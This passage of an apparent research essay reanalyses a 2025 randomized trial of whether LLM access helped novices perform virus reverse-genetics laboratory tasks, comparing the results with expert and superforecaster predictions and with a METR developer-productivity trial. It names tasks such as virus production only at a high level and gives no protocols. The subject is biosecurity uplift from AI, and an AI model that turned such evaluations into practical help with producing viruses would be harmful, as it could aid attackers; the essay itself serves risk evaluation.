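Parry and colleagues report forecasts of the 2025 result only for the primary endpoint, so the investigators' planning assumptions are the only published predictions for the core tasks. For cell culture, the investigators were close on the internet-only group, assuming 53% would succeed when 55% did, but they underestimated the LLM group, assuming 58% when 69% succeeded. Their assumptions for the LLM group were much too high on the other two tasks. They assumed 85.5% would succeed at cloning, when 16% did, and 63% at virus production, when 18% did.

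Cell culture provides the best evidence that LLMs helped with a task. In a planned supporting analysis of the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference was significant (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, because they considered each task a distinct skill. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither this analysis nor the main one meets that threshold. They write in their discussion that LLM access "did improve cell culture performance", which is more confident than these figures justify.

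In a planned analysis, Hong and colleagues also checked whether LLMs helped some people more than others at cell culture. Participants who scored higher on a non-verbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed, with or without LLMs. They found no sign that the benefit of LLMs depended on reasoning ability or on earlier experience with biology or LLMs. With so few participants, though, they could have missed a small or moderate difference.

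Cloning explains how the LLM group could lead on most tasks but finish behind on the primary endpoint. The percentages imply that 14 people in the LLM group produced the virus, compared with 9 in the internet-only group. Only 4 of those 14 also completed the other core tasks, compared with 5 of the 9. The other 10 probably failed at cloning, which only 12 people in the LLM group managed. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for this task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, also reports frequent incorrect advice in the transcripts.

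Success was also concentrated in a few people. Five people in the internet-only group and four in the LLM group completed all three core tasks. If success on each task had been unrelated to success on the others, multiplying the three success rates would give about one person in the internet-only group and one or two in the LLM group. The actual numbers were higher because people who succeeded at one difficult task were more likely to succeed at another.

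### Speed and progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues registered a plan during the study, before unblinding, that included exploratory analyses of how long people took to succeed. They found the clearest difference in cell culture, where they report that the LLM group succeeded about six days earlier than the internet-only group (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days, p = 0.02). Half of the LLM group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. People in the LLM group typically needed three attempts, and those in the internet-only group four.

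The six-day figure is the difference between the two groups in the average time participants went without success over a period of about 53 days, counting the whole period for those who never succeeded. The average was 39.3 days in the internet-only group and 33.3 in the LLM group. The gap therefore reflects both faster success and the larger number of people in the LLM group who succeeded at all. The same kind of comparison showed no significant difference on any other task or on the primary endpoint.

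To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues had also registered a milestone for each task after micropipetting. A larger share of the LLM group reached it in cell culture (75% versus 65%), cloning (29% versus 24%) and RNA quantification (18% versus 9%), but again none of these differences was significant. In virus production, 13% of each group reached the milestone.

The virus production milestone was an odd measure of partial progress, since 14 people in the LLM group passed the final test and only 10 reached the milestone. The milestone required getting DNA into more than a quarter of the cells, while the final test measured how much virus the cells made, so a participant could evidently pass the test without reaching the milestone. Hong and colleagues lowered the final test's threshold after the trial.

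The researchers also divided these four tasks into smaller steps, starting with a participant's own report of having begun the task. The LLM group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of cloning. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17.

The LLM group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps aren't independent. If more people in one group start a task, that group is likely to stay ahead for several steps, even if the LLMs are no help later on. To allow for this, Hong and colleagues statistically modeled the furthest step each person reached and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLM access helped people get further. They don't list this analysis among those they specified in advance.

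In cloning, the LLM group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The forecasters had predicted how many people would finish all three core tasks. Someone who correctly believed that LLMs would help novices get started could still have greatly overestimated the number of finishers by assuming that this help would lead to many more of them.

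### The pooled estimate

So few people completed the harder tasks that separate comparisons could reveal little. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all five tasks. They did this post hoc, which means that they decided on the analysis after seeing the results. In outline, the model they chose is

$$
\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_j x_i + s_i
$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that participant $i$ succeeds at task $j$, $a_j$ reflects how easy the task is, and $s_i$ reflects the participant's skill. The indicator $x_i$ is 1 for people in the LLM group and 0 for everyone else, so $b_j$ is the effect of LLM access on task $j$. In the model, this effect can differ between tasks, but the five effects come from a common distribution. Strong evidence about one task, such as cell culture, therefore also shifts the estimates for tasks with less evidence.

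For the three core tasks together, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For a "typical" reverse-genetics task, including ones that nobody attempted in the trial, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that LLMs help at all is about 78% for the core tasks and 86% for a typical task. (The upper limit of 2.62 happens to be the same as the one for the primary endpoint.)

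Although fewer people in the LLM group finished the core tasks, the estimate for those tasks is above 1 because the model also uses the LLM group's lead on four of the five tasks. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data, since the gap on the primary endpoint was a single person. But it assumes that LLMs have broadly similar effects on different tasks. If they are good at explaining how to look after cells but bad at choosing DNA fragments, the success at cell culture makes the estimate too favourable for a sequence that includes cloning.

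Hong and colleagues tried four versions of the model and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The other three gave similar estimates of the average effect but differed more on individual tasks. Hong and colleagues conclude that LLMs gave novices a modest benefit and that an effect larger than about 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely.

The pooled estimate doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because the forecasters were predicting the observed success rates. But it does affect what we can infer from their error about their view of AI. The overall median forecasts of 12% without LLMs and 27% with them imply that LLMs would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside the model's interval for the core tasks. The trial's results are much harder to reconcile with the forecast that about a quarter of novices with LLMs would finish all three core tasks.

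## How much does one trial reveal about calibration and about who forecasts best?

Only four people in the LLM group and five in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks. With counts this small, the observed rate can differ noticeably from a forecast by chance alone, even if the forecaster judged the tasks and the participants correctly. Chance could plausibly explain the errors in some of the median forecasts but is very unlikely to explain the errors in others.

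### Could luck explain the misses?

Suppose that each of $n$ participants has the same probability $p$ of success, independently of the others. The binomial distribution gives the probability that at most $k$ of them succeed:

$$
P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}
$$

Four of the 77 people in the LLM group succeeded. If the true success rate had been 27%, the median forecast, four or fewer would have succeeded in about one in a million trials. At the superforecasters' median of 16%, a result that low would occur in about 0.4% of trials. If the internet-only group's true rate had been 12%, five or fewer of its 76 members would have succeeded in about 9% of trials, so its result would be unlucky but not unusual.

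| Assumed true rates (internet-only, LLM) | Chance of 5 or fewer successes, internet-only group | Chance of 4 or fewer successes, LLM group |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters: 12%, 27% | 9% | 1 in a million |
| Superforecasters: 8%, 16% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Virologists: 30%, 40% | 1 in 2 million | below 1 in 100 billion |
| Investigators' plan: 18.8%, 40.4% | 0.2% | below 1 in 100 billion |

Confidence intervals lead to the same conclusions. With the method Hong and colleagues chose for success rates, the 95% interval is about 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet-only group and about 2.0% to 12.6% for the LLM group. The forecasts of 8% and 12% for novices without AI fall within the internet-only interval, but every median in the table for novices with LLMs falls outside the LLM interval.

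These calculations assume that participants succeed or fail independently. Differences in talent don't violate that assumption if the participants are effectively random draws from a larger pool of novices, because each draw then has the same chance of success. But problems shared within a group would violate it. The two groups worked in separate spaces, so a contaminated incubator, for example, could have ruined many people's cells in one group and none in the other. Such problems would have to be severe to make the result consistent with the forecast. Even if the 77 people were only as informative as 38 independent ones, of whom two succeeded, a true rate of 27% would produce two or fewer successes in only about one in 1,400 trials.

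How dropouts are counted makes more difference. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 dropouts and irregular attenders as failures. But the survey, as Parry and colleagues describe it, asked what percentage of novices "would be able to complete" the tasks, and some forecasters may have had in mind only people who stayed to the end. Each group had 64 regular attenders, and the published rates imply that four succeeded with LLMs and five without. If only regular attenders count, the chance of so few successes in the LLM group is about 1 in 40,000 if the true rate was 27%, the overall median forecast, and 1.7% if it was 16%, the superforecasters' median. This noticeably weakens the case against the superforecasters' median, but the overall median still looks far too high.

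A more basic limitation is that the test applies to a single rate rather than to a forecaster. Forecasters who gave a median of 27% weren't claiming that the true rate was exactly 27%. One of them might also have seen a 10% chance that the tasks would be very hard, with a true rate of only 5%. At that rate, there is about a two-in-three chance that four or fewer people succeed, so this forecaster would have given the actual result, or a lower one, a probability of at least 6 or 7%. The result would have disappointed this forecaster but not come as a great surprise. Parry and colleagues published the group medians without each person's quantiles, so readers can't tell how many respondents had allowed for a result like this one.

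### Rates, gaps and ratios

The forecasts also imply how much LLMs add, and their accuracy on this depends on how it is measured. In the overall median forecasts, the LLM group leads by 15 percentage points. In the trial, it finished 1.4 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points behind to 6.9 points ahead. The 15-point lead is well outside that interval. The virologists' 10-point lead is also outside it, and the superforecasters' 8-point lead is just outside.

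But the same medians imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial refutes the predicted success rate in the LLM group and the predicted gap, but not the predicted ratio.

These verdicts are compatible because success rates can have a ratio of 2.25 and both be very low. Among all pairs of true rates with that ratio, the pair that best fits the data is about 3.6% without LLMs and 8.0% with them. Those rates would produce about three successes in the internet-only group and six in the LLM group, on average. The trial had five and four, a difference that modest good luck in the first group and bad luck in the second could explain. The gap between the two rates would be 4.4 points, which is also compatible with the trial. But both rates are less than a third of the median forecasts, so anyone who defends the predicted ratio this way has to accept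 that the predicted rates were too high.

The predicted ratio of 2.25 doesn't fit the data very well either. It is near the top of the interval, and testing it with the same method gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. Active Site's summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the average novice's uplift, apparently from the pooled model, and 2.25 is near the top of that range too. The data are some evidence against a doubling but don't rule it out.

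The gap in success rates shows how many more people could do the work with AI, but the ratio may be better for applying the result to a population with a different success rate without AI. Converting one into the other requires the success rate without AI. As an example of a worrying result that a future trial might find, METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points, the same gap that the median forecasts implied for 2025. That gap is a ratio of 2.25 if 12% of novices succeed without LLMs, as the median forecaster expected, and about 3.3 if 6.6% do, as in the trial.

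### What size of effect could the trial detect?

The trial did not refute the ratio, largely because it had little power once so few people succeeded. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Doubling the odds from the 6.6% success rate observed in the internet-only group would raise that rate to about 12%. Tripling the odds would raise it to about 17%, and Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting an effect that large.

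Researchers often distrust power calculations made after a trial, and they are right to when the calculation uses the effect the trial found, because the result then only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the trial's success rate without LLMs and choosing the effects themselves. Their figures are still rough because that success rate was estimated from five people.

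The median forecasts imply an odds ratio of about 2.7. If that had been the true effect, with novices as unsuccessful as they were, the trial would have had between a 36% and 73% chance of detecting it. A null result alone would therefore have been weak evidence against the forecasters' view of LLMs. Most of the evidence against that view comes from the LLM group having fewer successes than the control group.

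To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited. Researchers could instead raise the success rate by making the tasks easier or giving people more time. Active Site says its data suggest "with some confidence" that LLMs didn't have a large effect, which is fair if "large" means more than about two and a half times, though many people would also call a doubling large.

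### Were the superforecasters really better?

The superforecasters' median forecasts of the success rates were closest to the result, and the virologists' were furthest from it. The order of these two groups reverses for the ratio between the rates. The virologists' medians of 30% and 40% imply a ratio of 1.33, which is closer to the observed 0.79 than the superforecasters' ratio of about 2. It also almost exactly matches the pooled model's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks.

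That comparison uses a ratio of medians, which can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' ratios. The same problem affects differences. Suppose three virologists forecast 10%, 30% and 35% for the internet-only group and 40%, 90% and 38%, respectively, for the LLM group. The medians are 30% and 40%, which give a ratio of 1.33. But two of the three expect LLMs to at least triple the success rate, and the median of their individual ratios is 3. The real virologists may not have disagreed in this way, but the published medians can't rule it out. The ratio also has a ceiling, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Someone who expects 30% to succeed without AI can't forecast a ratio above 3.3, while someone who expects 8% can go as high as 12.5.

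Even on the success rates, the evidence for differences between groups of forecasters is weak. Parry and colleagues ran four tests, and none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison | Rate being forecast | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | LLM group | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Virologists against everyone else | Internet-only group | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
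| Superforecasters against all experts | LLM group | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |
| Superforecasters against all experts | Internet-only group | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |

In the last row, the experts' median is more than twice the superforecasters', yet the p-value is 0.727, as one would expect if the two groups hardly differed. This is probably because Parry and colleagues report medians but used t-tests, which compare means. A few very high forecasts among the superforecasters could have raised their group's mean towards the experts' without changing its median. A rank-based test would have suited these data better and might have found clearer differences.

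Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on who happened to be in the sample. A computer draws 30 superforecasters at random from the original 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the biosecurity experts and the virologists, recalculates the medians, and repeats the process many times. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters had the lowest median for both groups of novices, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering "robust". That's generous, since it might fail in nearly a quarter of the draws, although the criterion is demanding because all three groups have to be in this order for both rates.

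A footnote provides somewhat stronger evidence for the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 respondents by accuracy on 12 questions. The top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If rank were unrelated to group, the top 15 would include about six superforecasters and three virologists on average. It would include ten or more superforecasters about 1.6% of the time, and no virologists about 1.5% of the time. These percentages would be more convincing if the cutoff had been fixed beforehand, but Parry and colleagues say that they chose the top 20% arbitrarily and tried other cutoffs.

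The superforecasters probably did better on this trial, but that doesn't show they would do better on the next one. The bootstrap and the ranking deal with luck in which forecasters took part, not luck in which event they were forecasting, and recruiting 770 forecasters instead of 77 wouldn't change that. All of the group medians were too high, so the group with the lowest forecasts was bound to look best. If 22 or more people in the LLM group had succeeded instead of four, the virologists' median for that group would have been closer than the superforecasters'. One trial can't distinguish people who are good at forecasting from people who tend to give low numbers and were asked about something that turned out to be rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on 38 questions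 covering a wider set of subjects and found them about equally accurate overall.

### Twelve questions about one trial

A forecaster's errors on the 12 questions were probably closely related, which makes the questions a weaker test than 12 unrelated ones would be. Parry and colleagues don't list the questions, but the trial reported success rates for five tasks and the primary endpoint in each of two groups, which would make exactly 12. Whatever the questions were, the same people attempted all the tasks in the same laboratory, virus production depended on cell culture, and the primary endpoint combined three of the tasks. A forecaster who overestimated the novices would tend to be too high on most questions because of that one mistake.

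A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information remains. If the errors on any two of $n$ questions have a correlation of $\rho$, the average error over all of them is about as informative as the average over this many independent questions:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}
$$

Twelve questions about one trial are equivalent to only 1.8 independent questions if the correlation between questions, $\rho$, is 0.5, and to 2.8 if it is 0.3. The true correlation is unknown, but adding a hundred more questions about the same trial would barely help, because the effective number of independent questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/\rho$.

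*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) discusses the scoring problem this creates. If a contest includes the same event twice under different names, that event counts for more in everyone's accuracy score. The paper suggests it might be better to weight blocks of related events equally, however many questions each contains. The 12 questions would then count as one block. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) had 170 people each forecast 15 quantities from areas including economics, politics and popular entertainment. This design is more informative because someone who is wrong about film revenues has no particular reason to be wrong in the same direction about an exchange rate.

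Even when questions are independent, it takes many of them to reveal much about skill. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by $\delta$, luck alone makes the difference between their average Brier scores over $N$ independent questions vary with a standard deviation of less than $\delta/\sqrt{N}$. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives this limit and concludes that, for $\delta = 0.1$ and $N = 100$, a difference of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, is good evidence that one forecaster is better.

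On one question, the same standard would require a difference in Brier scores of more than 0.2. If two people's probabilities differ by 0.1, their scores on that question can't differ by more than 0.2, so no single result could meet the standard. Parry and colleagues used quantile forecasts, so these exact numbers don't apply to their survey, but it has the same shortage of events.

*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) examined a contest in which 57 people forecast all 64 matches. The researchers assumed that the winner's probabilities were exactly right, simulated the tournament many times, and rescored everyone's original forecasts against each set of simulated results. Even with the true probabilities, the winner came first in only 28.2% of the simulations. Raising that figure to 95% would have taken about 576 matches.

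Short contests also favour people who take risks. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulated a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times and found that lucky unskilled predictors did better than honest, highly skilled ones. When many people forecast only a few questions, some bold guessers will happen to be right, and they will usually outscore anyone who hedges sensibly. The 15 most accurate respondents in the wet-lab survey may likewise include several who were simply very pessimistic about novices.

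### What the survey can show about calibration

A single trial can measure accuracy but not calibration. *On Individual Risk* (2014) judges calibration over a long sequence of events and treats it as a minimal "sanity check" on a forecaster.

Having 77 forecasters does not make up for having only one outcome, because they had read about the same technology and were predicting the same trial, so their errors were far from independent. Each person's 25th and 75th percentiles should have the outcome between them half of the time. If only ten of the 77 ranges contained 5.2%, the group might seem badly overconfident, but well-calibrated forecasters can also miss together. For example, if 77 perfectly calibrated weather forecasters all give a 20% chance of rain, it will rain on one in five such days, and all 77 will be surprised together.

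A poor median also doesn't show that the individual forecasters were poorly calibrated, because a group can be consistently wrong about a particular kind of case even when every member is calibrated overall. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes two weather experts and a year divided into thirds. It never rains in the middle third, and it rains with probability 2/3 in the other two. One expert can't tell the first third from the middle, so gives a 1/3 chance of rain throughout both. The other can't tell the middle third from the last, so gives a 1/3 chance throughout those two. Both are calibrated, because it rains on a third of the days for which each of them says 1/3. But in the middle third they both say 1/3 every day, so their median is also 1/3, even though it never rains.

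Testing calibration properly would take many more trials. If a forecaster's 25th-to-75th-percentile ranges contained the outcome only 30% of the time instead of 50%, that would be serious overconfidence. Even so, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 47 independent results. METR would ideally like a trial of this kind every six months, and at that rate collecting the results would take about 23 years.

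A single result can still count heavily against a forecaster who was very confident. Suppose someone gave a 1% chance that the LLM group's success rate would be 6% or less. If events given a 1% chance happen 1% of the time for well-calibrated forecasters and 20% of the time for overconfident ones, the result multiplies the odds that this person is overconfident by 20. The median of 27% doesn't show whether anyone made a forecast that confident. The individual quantiles would, and Parry and colleagues could publish them without names.

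## Why did most forecasters expect more help from AI than was found?

The median forecast for the LLM group was about 22 percentage points too high. Some of that error came from underestimating how hard the tasks were, but most of it, in percentage points, came from overestimating how much LLMs help. The median forecast for novices without LLMs was only about 5 points too high. The medians implied that LLMs would add 15 points, but the trial found a 1.4-point loss, which accounts for the other 16 points or so.

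The difficulty of the tasks matters more if the effect of LLMs is measured as a ratio. The median forecasts implied that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 2.25. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded without LLMs, that ratio would give a success rate of about 15% in the LLM group. This would remove more than half of the 22 points, even if forecasters still expected LLMs to multiply success by the same amount.

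Parry and colleagues report the forecasters' predictions but not their reasons, so any explanation is partly conjecture. The trial's data and other forecasting studies still make some explanations more plausible than others.

### Completing all three tasks

The share of a group that completed all three core tasks couldn't be higher than the share that completed the hardest one, which was 12% in the internet-only group (virus production) and 16% in the LLM group (cloning). For a forecast of 27% in the LLM group to be correct, at least 27% had to succeed at each task, and that would have been enough only if exactly the same people succeeded at all three. If the tasks were equally hard and success at one was unrelated to success at the others, novices would have needed a success rate of about 65% on each ($0.65^3 \approx 0.27$). Only cell culture in the LLM group went that well.

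Active Site describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. With the observed rates, that product is 1.2% for the internet-only group and 2.0% for the LLM group, less than half the actual rate in each. The product is too low partly because only people who had kept cells alive could attempt virus production, so multiplying by the cell culture rate counts that requirement twice. Dropouts also made failures on the three tasks correlated, because someone who left in the first week failed all of them. The table shows how many people would have completed all three tasks under each assumption.

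| | Internet-only group | LLM group |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all three task rates | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Product of cloning and virus production only | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| The same, among regular attenders | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Actual number | 5 | 4 |
| Median forecast | 9 | 21 |

These two corrections still leave a gap. If cloning and virus production had been unrelated among regular attenders, there would have been about a 2% chance of five or more people in the internet-only group completing both, and about a 20% chance of four or more doing so in the LLM group. Luck could explain the LLM group's result, but the internet-only group's result is more likely to have arisen because some people were better at laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found some evidence of this in cell culture, where each standard deviation on the non-verbal reasoning test was associated with nearly double the odds of success.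 They didn't run the same analysis for cloning or virus production because too few people succeeded.

Perhaps the forecasters pictured a novice getting through one typical task and didn't allow enough for the other two. This is conjecture, since there are no published forecasts from them for the separate tasks. It also probably isn't the full explanation, because the investigators combined all three tasks in their planning assumptions, with a reasonable allowance for correlation, and still arrived at 40.4% for the LLM group.

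The forecasters' largest mistake was about cloning, and misjudging one task that badly is enough to ruin a forecast for the whole sequence. If they had used the actual success rates for cloning and changed nothing else, they would have predicted that about 5.9% of the internet-only group and 7.2% of the LLM group would complete the sequence. That is between four and six people in each group, close to the trial's actual results of five in the internet-only group and four in the LLM group. The match is partly luck, because their assumptions for virus production were also far too high, which raised the prediction, while treating cloning as unrelated to the other tasks lowered it.

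Small expected gains from AI also multiply across a sequence of tasks. If LLMs make success at each of three independent tasks 1.3 times as likely, they make success at all three about 2.2 times as likely. A forecaster could therefore have reached the ratio in the median forecasts by expecting modest help with every task, but in the trial the LLM group did slightly worse at cloning.

### From test scores to laboratory work

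The investigators had expected LLMs to help most with cloning. This seemed reasonable because choosing which DNA fragments to join is work with sequences and text. Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning problems. The models also scored well in virology. According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

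Forecasters could naturally have inferred from benchmarks that a novice with an AI model would do well in a laboratory. METR seems to think they did, writing that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone. But nobody has published evidence that the forecasters reasoned this way.

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why a model with high benchmark scores might not help a novice. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert who uses a model can spot a bad answer or ask a better question, while a novice may be unable to do either. This matters most for cloning, where the models' advice on sequences and materials was often wrong. Following a wrong answer can set a novice back by days in the laboratory, even if the same error would lose the model only one mark on a test.

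They also suggest that text is a poor way to teach physical skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Participants in both groups did name YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. But if physical skill had been the main obstacle, LLMs should have helped least in cell culture, which depends heavily on it, and the evidence that they helped is strongest there. The LLM group fell behind in cloning, which involves laboratory work but starts with a problem that can be solved on a computer.

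Participants may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Hong and colleagues report that 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or equipment might have helped a model find a fault. (They could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models, so some of these people may have shown images to Claude.)

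There is little evidence that better use of the LLM would have led to more success. Within the LLM group, neither heavier text use nor more image uploads significantly predicted success at cell culture. The odds ratio for each standard deviation was 1.39 for text use (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for image uploads (0.59 to 1.52). These intervals are wide, and people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit. Hong and colleagues also tested this relationship only for cell culture, although good prompting may matter more in cloning.

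LLMs helped novices far more in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues than in the laboratory, possibly because the researchers had already written the questions, while people in a laboratory had to work out what had gone wrong and what to ask. This explanation is also conjecture, since no study has varied only this factor.

METR and Hong and colleagues warn that the trial may understate what experienced users could do, since the organisers gave participants only a short course in using LLMs. METR adds that other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system released since the trial, which they say makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences. Such a tool might have helped with the task where the LLM group struggled.

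These are good reasons not to treat the trial as an upper limit on how much the models could help an attacker. They don't make the forecasts more accurate, because the question was about novices in an eight-week trial, not skilled users with specialised tools.

Forecasters may also have been too optimistic because, like the internet-only group, they were judging help they hadn't received. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the LLM group came to think that the models were helping them less, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the LLM group's disappointment probably wasn't just general discouragement.

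### Forecasts of other experiments

People also overestimate the effects of treatments unrelated to AI. DellaVigna and Vivalt found this in social science, using a website where researchers post projects and ask for predictions. The 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024 received 53,298 forecasts. Hong and colleagues cite the finding when discussing their own trial.

The average forecast was still a good guide to which treatments had larger effects, so a reader can correct for the bias by shrinking the forecasts towards zero. In a later version of their abstract, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend doing this and giving more weight to people with a record of accuracy. For the wet-lab trial, halving the expected 15-point gain would have lowered the forecast for the LLM group from 27% to 19.5%. Removing the whole gain would still have left a forecast of 12%, more than twice the actual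 rate. Forecasters also overestimated the rate for the group without AI, which a tendency to overestimate effects can't explain.

One possible reason forecasters tend to overestimate effects is that successful treatments get more attention than unsuccessful ones, so people who recall earlier studies remember too many large effects. Researchers also tend to test ideas they already have some reason to believe in, and forecasters may find those reasons persuasive. Enthusiasm about AI is a less convincing explanation, because forecasters have usually guessed too low when predicting AI's scores on biology benchmarks.

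The format of a survey's questions could contribute too. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) varied this format for questions about three studies in development economics. Most variations made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when a slider covered a wider range. A scale from 0% to 100% is very wide for a result near 5%. Parry and colleagues don't describe how respondents entered their answers, so it is unknown whether this affected the wet-lab survey. Any such effect would probably have raised the forecasts for both groups.

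In the social science data, expertise in a field didn't make forecasts more accurate, and academics were only slightly more accurate than other people. More confident forecasters were less accurate. But people who forecast one study well tended to do well on others. These results make it less surprising that virologists did worse than superforecasters, who are selected for their past accuracy.

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, studied the role of expertise in more detail. They ran an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people did the same simple task under 18 conditions, such as higher pay or a comparison with other workers. They told 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, was off by 5% of the average score, and was more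 accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

Seniority, citations, field and earlier work on the topic didn't improve accuracy. PhD students were at least as accurate as the experts. Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors but were just as good at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. The average ranking by online workers had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts. The less expert groups' errors came mostly from misjudging how much people would do overall, which shifted all their forecasts up or down together.

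Forecasters in the wet-lab survey had to predict levels, the kind of judgement on which non-experts did worse. They also seem to have had less evidence to use. The experts in the online experiment knew three results from the same task, while no large trial of novices in a laboratory existed before 2025.

DellaVigna and Pope found that the average of just five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than a single expert's, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The medians in the wet-lab survey all erred in the same direction, so averaging couldn't have removed the error.

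### The trial of software developers

The closest parallel in AI is a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced software developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

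The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts for forecasts, giving them details of the design and paying them more for accurate answers. The economics experts predicted a 39% reduction and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

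The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their estimates of how long tasks would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, and the correlation was similar for tasks without AI. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up, and even after the study they believed it had made them 20% faster. The novices in the laboratory, by contrast, became less impressed with LLMs as they used them.

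If people can misjudge AI's effect on work they have just done, forecasters who rely on their own experience with chatbots, or on reports from enthusiastic users, could easily be too optimistic. In a survey about AI and productivity published in May 2026, METR (2026) warns that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

The two trials probably had disappointing results for partly different reasons. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One, which can't apply to laboratory novices, was that the developers already knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Another was that the AI was unreliable, which could apply to both trials. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Experienced developers lose time correcting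 the mistakes they see, whereas novices may not notice them. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative because the trial was too small to test each one properly.

These results came out in July 2025, before the wet-lab survey, but Parry and colleagues don't say how many respondents knew about them. Most forecasters still overestimated AI's help, though an example of experts making the same mistake had been public for a few months.

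METR has since found signs that AI now speeds developers up. It began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. In a February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than its estimates. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

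The developers' original prediction of a 24% reduction is well within the later range for the returning participants, so the developers may have expected the right effect too soon. Forecasters in biology could have made the same mistake about timing. Confirming this would take another wet-lab trial, and even if it found a large effect in 2026, their forecasts for the summer of 2025 would still be wrong.

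## How have predictions fared against benchmarks and other uplift studies?

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about biology tests, underestimating how well AI models would do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and generalist forecasters when LLMs would match a top team of virologists on a difficult test, and most expected this after 2030. A model had already done it by the time the institute published the forecasts in July 2025, when Active Site's novices were still working in the laboratory.

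### The virology test

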